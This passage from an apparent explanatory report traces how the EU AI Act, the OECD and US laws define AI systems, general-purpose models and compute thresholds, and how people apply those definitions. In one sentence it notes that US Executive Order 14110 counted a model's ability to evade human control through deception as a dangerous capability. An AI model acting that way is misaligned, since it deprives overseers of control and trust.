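| AI Act, 2024 | "Varying levels" | "May exhibit" | Inference from input |

Of the main changes in the OECD's November 2023 revision, only adaptiveness appeared there first, which complicates the usual account that the OECD wrote the definition and the EU adopted it. Sun and colleagues list five phrases as OECD additions that the AI Act took from the revised text. Two of them, "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy", were already in the OECD's 2019 definition. The other three concern inference, implicit objectives and physical environments, and European institutions had published versions of each before the revision. The Commission's definition also included "content"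 more than two years before the OECD's did.

The OECD and the EU were drafting at the same time, so publication dates cannot show who thought of each phrase. The OECD said it wanted its revision to encourage alignment with the EU and Japan. Sun and colleagues' broader conclusion that the OECD and the EU influenced each other fits the texts better than their list of borrowed phrases does.

### What the grammar of Article 3(1) requires

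"Varying levels of autonomy" sets no minimum, because a scale can start at zero, as the levels of driving automation do. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act implies that the level must be above zero, because it explains that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They create no duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

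Even so, the requirement excludes very little. A payroll program that runs unattended overnight has some independence from people. So does a translation program that waits for a user to press a button, since the user doesn't choose the words of the translation.

The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Suppose a hospital has two copies of a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. One never changes after installation, and the other retrains every night on the day's cases. Both can be AI systems under Article 3(1), and the difference between them has no consequence under that article.

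The difference does matter for safety because, as the OECD's *What is AI?* points out, later adaptation can invalidate what a developer showed about a system's safety at deployment. The developer of the retraining program would have to give assurances about every future version, whatever data it encounters, which is much harder than testing a fixed program. The OECD suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process so that a system certified as fair does not become biased later.

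The AI Act handles this problem in a separate definition, that of "substantial modification". This is a change, made after a system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The hospital program's nightly retraining need not count if the provider planned it and assessed it in advance, but it may count if the program drifts in a way nobody planned and no longer meets the requirements. The law therefore distinguishes learning systems from fixed ones to some extent, but only after both have qualified as AI.

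Most of the other words in Article 3(1) also exclude little. All software is machine-based. The definition covers both explicit and implicit objectives, its list of outputs is open-ended because it begins with "such as", and nearly any output can influence some physical or virtual environment. The definition therefore relies on the phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" to separate AI from other software.

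Recital 12 confirms this by calling the capability to infer "a key characteristic". It describes inference as both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. It also names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible. The Council's 2022 definition listed the same two groups, so the recital keeps the list that the legislators removed from the article.

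The recital excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The payroll program therefore falls outside the definition, however independently it runs. A harder case is a program that diagnoses infections by combining several hundred rules doctors have written about their symptoms. The recital includes systems that infer from "encoded knowledge", as this program does, but people wrote all of its rules. A wrong diagnosis could harm the patient whether or not the program counts as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give companies further help in deciding which systems the definition covers.

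### The argument over "infers"

The definition's reliance on the verb "infer" has drawn criticism. In the Aspen Digital handbook's section on the OECD's definitions and their descendants, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, Margaret Mitchell calls the 2023 wording "stunningly unclear". Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that outside machine learning "infer" usually means reasoning or forming a judgement, so the definition encourages people to believe that the software thinks.

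Mitchell also argues that the definition covers the wrong systems. Many systems that people call AI do not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense. Her examples are the early chatbot ELIZA, the translation program SYSTRAN and the chess computer Deep Blue. But a traditional weather forecasting system, which people generally don't consider AI, meets the definition because it takes in temperatures and wind speeds, applies the equations of physics and produces predictions that influence what farmers plant.

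The OECD uses "infer" more broadly than Mitchell does. In its explanation, a system infers when it computes an output by passing input through one or more models and algorithms. The OECD counts Deep Blue as AI because, although engineers supplied the rules of chess, the good moves came largely from the machine's ability to reason about how a game might continue. This broader meaning answers the objection about Deep Blue but strengthens the one about weather forecasts, because a forecasting system also passes input through a model.

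The OECD adds that "infer" should also refer to the building phase, when developers or machines derive a model from data or other input. But it also accepts models that people build by hand, so this doesn't set machine learning apart from physics equations. The OECD concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, so a regulator who needs one has to find it elsewhere, as the EU tried to do with Recital 12.

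Mitchell is less persuasive when she argues that removing "human-defined" makes AI seem to exist apart from the people who make it. The OECD replies that one can always trace a system's objectives, even implicit ones, to a person who started its development. Removing the words also addresses Walker's worry about agents that set their own goals, which could need more supervision than agents whose goals a person has written down.

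Her remaining objection is that the definition omits training data, which is often created by people whose rights developers may have infringed by using it. The AI Act defines training data separately, which is probably better, because a definition of AI that required training data would exclude the doctors' program.

### No trace of the reactive and learning types

None of these texts uses Hintze's four types. The terms "reactive machine", "limited memory" and "theory of mind" do not appear in the EU expert group's 2018 paper, the OECD's definitions, Article 3 or Recital 12. The expert group does mention self-awareness, the name of Hintze's fourth type, but only as one of the abilities, like common sense reasoning, that general AI would need.

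The closest parallel to Hintze's scheme is the expert group's distinction between rational systems and learning rational systems. The group could have read Hintze's essay, which had been online for two years by then, but it cited Russell and Norvig as its source. Its test also differs from Hintze's. Hintze separates Deep Blue from self-driving cars because only the cars retain information about the recent past. Under the expert group's test, both would be plain rational systems unless they revised their own rules after acting.

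Sun and colleagues' chain of influence does not include Hintze either, but this is weaker evidence because their academic search covered databases of scholarly papers, where an essay for the general public is unlikely to appear. Comparing the wording is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone having cited him.

The popular split between machines that only react and machines that learn has a counterpart in "adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD explained the phrase by pointing to products that change in use and did not cite a typology. The legal distinction also differs from the popular one. Most people would call an image classifier a learning machine because it learned from photographs, but if its developer freezes it before release, it has no adaptiveness after deployment.

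### How the wording spread

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledged the sources of its definition in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations published in January 2023. Sun and colleagues quote the note: "adapted from: OECD Recommendation on AI: 2019; ISO/IEC 22989:2022". NIST kept the sentence on varying levels of autonomy. Its definition does not mention adaptiveness because NIST published it ten months before the OECD's revision.

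The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024 that follows the revised OECD text almost word for word. The treaty keeps the comparison between different systems, which avoids the ambiguity that remains in the AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, describes an AI system as one that infers outputs with various levels of autonomy and adaptability. It separately defines AI itself by human intellectual abilities such as learning and reasoning, a definition closer to the one in the American defence act of 2018.

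A Brazilian bill of 2023, which the IAPP's *International Definitions of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, covers systems "designed to infer how to achieve a given set of objectives" through machine learning or logic and knowledge representation. This closely resembles the Council of the EU's wording of December 2022, which the final AI Act's definition did not keep. The similarity suggests that the Brazilian drafters used a European draft, but the bill's text alone cannot prove it.

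Colorado's AI law of May 2024 adopted the revised OECD definition but removed both autonomy and adaptiveness. The law still requires that a system infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its main duties apply to systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Colorado later postponed the law, so its courts had not tested the definition when Custis and colleagues wrote. Still, the definition probably covers nearly the same systems as the EU's, because the two missing phrases exclude so few.

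A 2024 California statute kept autonomy but changed the grammar, defining AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Read literally, this describes one system whose autonomy changes, which is the misunderstanding the OECD had tried to prevent a year earlier. On that reading, a program with a fixed level of autonomy would not be AI, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend.

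Other state proposals did not follow the OECD definition. MultiState's *What Is AI?* describes a Rhode Island bill that defined AI as "any technology that can simulate human intelligence" and listed examples such as natural language processing. That wording is closer to the tests of human likeness that Congress adopted in 2018 than to anything in the AI Act.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change the definition of an AI system. The amendments to Article 3 added definitions for two sizes of smaller company and clarified "safety component", a term that helps to decide which systems face the Act's high-risk requirements. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still qualifies as a safety component, whatever its level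 of autonomy and whether or not it learns.

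## How narrow and general AI became general-purpose AI in law

The distinction between narrow and general AI influenced the EU AI Act more clearly than section 238(g), although neither term appears in that section or in Article 3 of the Act. In 2023, the Act's negotiators defined a new category, the general-purpose AI model, in contrast to narrow AI. This category now determines the duties of companies that make large language models. By then, European documents had already used "general" in two other senses.

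### Two definitions of general AI

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI defined narrow and general AI in a paper of December 2018, which it finalised the following April. In the 2018 version, a narrow system performs "one or few specific tasks" and a general system can perform most activities humans can do. The group considered every system then in use to be narrow. It also treated weak and strong AI as older names for narrow and general AI, which leaves out Searle's question of whether a machine can have a mind.

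These definitions leave a gap between AI that performs a few tasks and AI that performs most human activities. Few products fell into this gap in 2018. A current chatbot may, because it performs far more than a few tasks but cannot fix a roof or look after a toddler.

The 2022 ISO/IEC standard closes most of the gap, because the chatbot meets its looser definition of general AI. It defines narrow AI as "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem" but gives no number of tasks at which a system stops being narrow. That is tolerable in a shared vocabulary, but a law that imposes duties on only one of the two categories needs a better test.

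### Why intended purpose suits narrow AI

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for general AI. It sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, which the final Act still defines as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies that use in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

This works well for a program that ranks job applicants. The maker states that use in the instructions, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the maker has to manage the program's risks, check its training data and document its accuracy. The maker can do this because it knows roughly who will use the program and on what kinds of applications. It can collect applications for the relevant jobs and test whether the program ranks women lower than equally qualified men.

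Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, writes that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind. It expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. Suppliers of components, including trained models, only had to cooperate "as appropriate" with the provider of the finished system.

A large language model has no single use. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, and its maker cannot test every use in advance. A recruitment firm that builds a ranking tool on the model may never see the training data it would have to check for bias. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating such models under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* similarly describes how a framework made for narrowly defined uses had to accommodate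 technologies with "multiple, shifting purposes".

### The Council's general purpose AI systems

National governments noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT was released. The presidency of the Council rotates among them every six months, and the government that holds it writes the compromise drafts. Most of these drafts have the same title, so readers can tell them apart only by date.

Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the EU in late 2021. In its progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021), it explained that a general purpose system might be built into another company's product, where the system's maker had little or no influence over compliance. Slovenia therefore proposed to treat whoever gave the system a specific purpose as the provider. The Council's draft of 29 November added that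 general purpose systems have no intended purpose under the Act, so selling one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

That followed from the Commission's approach, since a system with no purpose cannot have a high-risk purpose. But it gave all the duties to the recruitment firm, which knew the least about the model.

After taking over the presidency, France reversed this in May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), was meant to divide duties more fairly between the makers of general purpose systems and the companies that build on them. If a general purpose system could be used for a high-risk purpose, its maker had to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data and accuracy. For this rule, the draft kept the Commission's term "intended purpose" but defined it as any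 possible high-risk use, whether or not the maker intended it.

The French draft also exempted small and medium-sized companies, and it let any maker avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the maker had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Even so, the rule rewarded companies for adding a sentence to their instructions, which does not make a model safer.

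The French draft still used "general" in a different sense from "general AI". It covered systems that the provider intended "to perform generally applicable functions", and its first examples were image and speech recognition. A speech recogniser is narrow AI under both the expert group's and the ISO/IEC definitions because it does one thing. It qualified as general purpose under the draft because a hospital, a bank and a car maker could each use it for something different.

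Critics wanted a clearer distinction between general purpose AI systems and others. An article published by the OECD, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, argued that the drafts made the two hard to tell apart, and proposed considering whether a system has a fixed purpose. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* collected other suggestions. Alexandra Belias of the AI company DeepMind recommended adding criteria such as the range of tasks a model can perform. Andrea Miotti of the AI research lab Conjecture preferred the term "foundation models" because AI researchers understood it better. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face suggested that regulators classify systems by their uses. The final Act comes closest to Belias's suggestion, although none of the drafts attributes the idea to DeepMind.

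The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency and days after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Futurium's *Council of EU*, some high-risk requirements would apply to general purpose systems, but only after a later implementing act specified how. Kutterer explains that this postponed a clash between governments with diverging views. BusinessEurope, which lobbies for European companies, objected that broad regulation of general purpose AI conflicted with the Act's risk-based approach. The objection is right about the original design, which regulated uses, but it assumes that the company using a system can control the risk, which is often not the case with large language models.

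### From foundation models to the final term

The European Parliament moved more slowly and so had time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it proposed duties for "foundation models", a term that Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University had introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They used it for models that are trained on broad data, generally with "self-supervision at scale", and can be adapted to many tasks. In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the data itself. For example, a model predicts the next word of a sentence, and the training process compares the prediction with the actual word.

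Parliament wanted to regulate these models before anyone built them into a product. Its proposal would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish summaries of copyrighted training material.

The Council, by now under Spain's presidency, then had to merge its text with Parliament's. Its negotiating note of 17 October 2023 contains the clearest evidence that the old typology influenced the new category. In it, the Council distinguished foundation models from "more traditional narrow AI models" by their numerous capabilities, and on that basis suggested defining a foundation model as one "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks".

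Shortly before a meeting on 1 December, Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support Spain's approach. In a joint paper that November, the three governments had argued for mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct because they feared that binding rules for the models themselves would hold back European developers.

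The Council of the EU's compromise of 28 November 2023 replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", a term the presidency considered technology-neutral. The compromise also made codes of practice a way to comply and reserved the heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. The law firm CMS notes that the final Act does not mention foundation models.

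| Text | Term | What makes it general |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | No such category |
| Council, November 2021 | General purpose AI system | "Able to perform generally applicable functions" |
| Council, May 2022 | General purpose AI system | The provider intends it to perform such functions |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Broad training data, "generality of output" and adaptability to many tasks |
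| Council presidency, October 2023 | Foundation model | Competence at "a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Council presidency, November 2023 | General-purpose AI model | The same, with a mention of self-supervision at scale |
| AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | The same, plus "significant generality" |

The AI Act's phrase "self-supervision at scale" very probably came from the Stanford report, directly or through another text, since it is distinctive and appears in both. The ISO/IEC standard describes general AI as performing satisfactorily on a broad range of tasks, while the Act describes a general-purpose model as performing competently on a wide range of them. The ideas are almost the same, but the two texts share little wording and the Council's drafts do not cite the standard, so the resemblance does not show that the Act borrowed from it.

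### How the category differs from AGI

To count as general-purpose under the Act, an AI model must be competent at many tasks, but it doesn't have to match people at any of them. AGI in the stricter sense would need human-level ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Act also doesn't require common sense reasoning, self-awareness or the ability to choose its own purpose, which the expert group listed among the challenges to achieving general AI. As Kutterer notes, the Act does not define AGI.

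MediaLaws' *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* also warns against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI, because general-purpose systems cannot generalise outside their training data. That reason is weak because the technology's capabilities change. The legal difference would remain even if such systems could generalise in this way. An AGI model on the EU market would almost certainly count as a general-purpose AI model, since it could do everything the definition requires and more. Regulators can therefore apply the Act to it without deciding whether it is AGI.

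### The test for significant generality

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act defines this special type of AI model without first defining "AI model", a practice that Sun and colleagues criticise.

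The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, but under Recital 98, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the scope of the duties for general-purpose AI models. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The figure is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds it and produces text, but the Commission does not count the model as general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. In the French draft of 2022, speech recognition had been the leading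 example of a general purpose function.

A direct test of abilities would be more faithful to the definition. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who compared the terms in the drafts before the final agreement, concluded that the definition of a foundation model should rest on its general-purpose capabilities, measured by standardised methods. The Spanish note of October 2023 had also planned official benchmarks for this purpose. Burden and colleagues (2025), whose framework Sun and colleagues describe, propose to test four groups of abilities:

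- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Such tests would identify a broad model trained with little compute, which a compute threshold might miss. But they take more work, and a company needs to know during development whether the rules will apply to it, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts.

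Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Kutterer asks why companies that build on narrow models do not get similar help, since biased training data is a problem in those models too. A hospital supplier that buys a narrow model for reading X-rays, for example, has to obtain this kind of information by contract. The difference results from how the Act developed and is hard to justify on safety grounds.

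### The systemic-risk threshold and how to rebut it

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have heavier duties. They must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Among other things, it considers the model's size, its benchmark results and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

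The threshold changed late in the negotiations. The October 2023 note proposed setting it at the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025. The November compromise put it at 10^26 FLOP, and the final agreement lowered it to 10^25. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26. She also predicted that any fixed threshold would become less accurate as developers got more ability out of less compute, which is why the Commission has the power to amend it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models above the threshold.

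A provider that crosses the threshold can contest the result:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. With the notification, it can submit arguments that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission examines the arguments. If it finds them insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

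The provider therefore has the burden of proof. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on poorly chosen data, and the model performs far worse than leading models on tests of coding, reasoning and biology. The company could submit those results to show that its model lacks capabilities like those of the most advanced models. Pointing out that the model's intended purpose is harmless would not be enough, since the class does not depend on a single use.

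Kutterer finds the definitions circular because systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as disinformation and harmful bias, had already appeared in smaller models. On a strict reading, they might not be "specific" to advanced models, however much harm they cause, and a company could argue this in a rebuttal. The Commission could reply that a familiar risk becomes a different one when a model is much better at causing it, for example when a system that once wrote clumsy malicious code becomes able to break into a well-defended network.

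### A worked example of training compute

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines also use:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

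Consider two models trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. The smaller has 8 billion parameters and the larger has 400 billion.

- **Smaller model:** 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- **Larger model:** 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model's training compute is about seven times the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23, so if it generates text it is probably general-purpose. Its compute is also about one-fourteenth of 10^25, so its provider has only the basic duties unless the Commission designates it. The larger model is above 10^25, so its provider has to notify the Commission. Under the November 2023 draft, which set the threshold at 10^26, neither model would have met the compute test.

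The formula can also be used to compare the two figures for generality. A model with one billion parameters, the size mentioned in Recital 98, would reach the Commission's figure of 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. If it were trained on 2 trillion tokens, it would use only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so it might satisfy the recital but not the Commission's figure.

The estimate covers one pass through the training data. The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a provider has to add the compute from later stages such as fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected examples. Recital 111 also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A model just below the threshold after its first training run can therefore cross it before release.

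### Foundation and frontier models in American law

The United States adopted a similar category shortly before Spain's compromise of 28 November 2023. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. The wording on broad data and self-supervision closely follows the Stanford definition, so the order and the AI Act very probably draw on the same source.

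The order added a condition that the European definition lacks: the model had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples were helping non-experts to make biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model with built-in safeguards against such uses could still meet the definition. This condition relates more directly to danger than "significant generality" does, but officials would have had to test a model to know whether it qualified.

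The order therefore used compute as an interim test for reporting. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold could apply to a model useful only in biology, which most people would call narrow. Here the drafters treated specialisation as a reason for more scrutiny. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before regulators had settled on a permanent test.

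California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This is nearly the same as the definition that the European Parliament proposed in 2023 and the EU later abandoned. The statute does not credit Parliament, and the wording may have come through another text. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10^26 operations.

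| | Generality | Training compute | Dangerous abilities | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | "Significant generality" | Above 10^25 creates a presumption | The provider can argue that there is no systemic risk | Not part of the test |
| Executive Order 14110 | Wide range of contexts | Reports above 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Part of the definition | Not part of the test |
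| California's SB 53 | "Generality of output" and many tasks | Above 10^26 | Part of the duties, not the definition | More duties above $500 million in revenue |

The larger model in the worked example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would face the EU's heavier duties but would fall below California's 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. Kutterer quotes a July 2023 paper on frontier models that suggested 10^26 as one simple approach, three months before the executive order used it. But people can easily arrive at the same round number independently, so the match is much weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared phrase.

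SB 53's revenue test concerns whether a company can afford to comply. A new company with a frontier model and little income has to publish basic information about the model, but it does not need the full safety framework required of a large developer, even though its model might be just as dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act has moved towards the same approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as some cheaper models made by distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Including distilled models addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, because such models can acquire much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks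 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois law also targets large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require these developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

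Three proposals in Congress would have greater consequences for the developers they cover. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If a definition covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to publish some extra documents under SB 53's threshold, but the MONITOR Act could keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it.

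## Surveys and trials of how people apply the definitions

Officials, companies and judges can apply the American and European definitions consistently to software only if they understand the words the same way. People usually agree that a chatbot is AI, but they disagree more about older statistical methods, including some that banks and hospitals use to make decisions about people.

### What researchers and policy documents called AI in 2019

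*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft et al., 2019) reports two surveys of AI researchers, recruited mainly through academic mailing lists. In the first, 98 researchers judged whether six technologies were AI, without being given a definition. They largely agreed about five. Most said that Apple's voice assistant Siri (93%), licence plate readers (80%) and software that compares police booking photos (74%) were AI. Only 11% said the same of infrared cameras, and nobody did of binoculars. They were divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% called AI.

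In earlier research in Seattle, city employees did not regard licence plate readers or booking photo software as AI. If a law had required them to list the city's AI systems, they could have left out these two, which most researchers would include.

Krafft and colleagues also sorted definitions of AI by Russell and Norvig's four approaches. Of the 18 researchers who wrote their own definition, 72% defined AI by rational thought or behaviour, meaning how well a system solves a problem, and the rest compared machines with people. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose among ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred one based on rationality.

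Krafft and colleagues examined 40 English-language documents on AI policy and ethics, published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Among the definitions in the others, 57% emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour.

The sorting was partly subjective. Two coders initially agreed on only 56% of the researchers' definitions. For the policy documents, at least two of three coders agreed in 95% of cases, but this is a weak test, because at least two of three people choosing at random among four categories would agree 62.5% of the time. A word count is more convincing. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions, compared with 28% of the researchers' definitions.

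The difference is probably real, but it isn't strictly between researchers and lawmakers. The policy documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, and one of the examples of a human comparison is from the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute.

Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparison with humans would draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use, so they recommended the OECD's 2019 definition instead. Their concern is now partly outdated, because current chatbots fit a definition based on human-like communication very well. It still applies to licence plate readers, which don't seem human.

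People still often define AI by comparing it to humans. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which participants' own definitions fell into four themes, including that AI mimics human intelligence and that it is a sentient, autonomous entity. The two most effective definitions the researchers tested made participants more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as conscious.

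### Which properties people can recognise

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports an experiment on whether people can sort AI systems by properties such as autonomy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran it with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. More than 360 respondents used four classification schemes in two rounds and produced more than 1,800 classifications.

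The results for the OECD (2022) scheme bear directly on the legal definitions. For all but two systems, most respondents correctly classified how autonomously the system acted. They were less accurate or less consistent about how a system had acquired its capabilities. An outsider can often see whether a program acts without human approval, but not whether it learned its rules from data or a programmer wrote them.

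This is awkward for the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, which depends much less on autonomy than on the word "infers", and therefore on how developers built the system.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published draft guidelines on 6 February 2025 to make the definition easier to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

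The Commission's guidelines require little autonomy. A program that waits for a person to type in data still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody controlled or specified exactly. Only systems that work entirely by manual control do not qualify. The guidelines also confirm that a system does not have to be adaptive.

The Commission judges whether a system infers mainly by looking at the building phase. A system qualifies if its developers used machine learning, or techniques that reason from encoded knowledge, to determine how it generates outputs. The Commission's examples include an email spam filter that learned from messages people had labelled, and early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The second example suggests that a program combining several hundred rules written by doctors is AI. But the guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" and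 do not explain how these differ.

The Commission excludes four groups of systems:

- Basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.
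- Some mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather model.

The general reason for excluding these systems is that they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. In the weather model, for example, the learned part speeds up an established calculation but does not change how the system makes decisions. For people who accept the guidelines, this also answers Margaret Mitchell's complaint that the definition covers traditional weather forecasting.

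The chess example is harder to defend because the OECD counts Deep Blue as AI, and Deep Blue also searched possible moves and scored the positions. The OECD and the Commission therefore seem to disagree about the same kind of program, although their definitions are almost identical. The Commission's own list of AI techniques includes "search and optimisation methods".

### The dispute over logistic regression

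The most consequential disagreement is about logistic regression, a statistical method that many banks use to score loan applicants. The bank gives each fact about an applicant a weight and adds up the results to get a total, *z*. It then converts the total into a probability of default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A computer finds the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers. The formula itself stays the same, and a clerk with a calculator could apply it. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so if the score counts as AI, the bank or its supplier will usually have the Act's heaviest duties for AI systems.

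In paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that this exempted systems based on logistic regression. In *What is an AI system?*, the law firm Hogan Lovells similarly listed linear regression among the excluded tools.

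The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reached the opposite conclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argued that the exclusion applies only where regression helps improve an optimisation method. When an agency uses regression to decide who gets public benefits, fitting the model changes how the agency makes decisions, and the Commission treats that differently.

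ICCL's reading makes better sense of the paragraph, which appears under a heading about improving mathematical optimisation. The drafting history also supports it. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) points out that the Council's 2022 draft of the Act named logistic regression as a machine learning technique.

But the Commission's explanation conflicts with Recital 12. The Commission wrote that the excluded models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, whereas under the recital the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. ICCL also objected to two of the Commission's tests. One treats long use of a system as a sign that it is only basic data processing, and the other excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could achieve. Both are poor guides to danger, since a method that banks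 have used for decades can still be harmful.

Lawyers also complained about the lack of a principle. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples, but predicted that many would welcome an exemption for regression. The Commission kept the disputed wording when it adopted the guidelines in July.

### Two credit scores that behave almost identically

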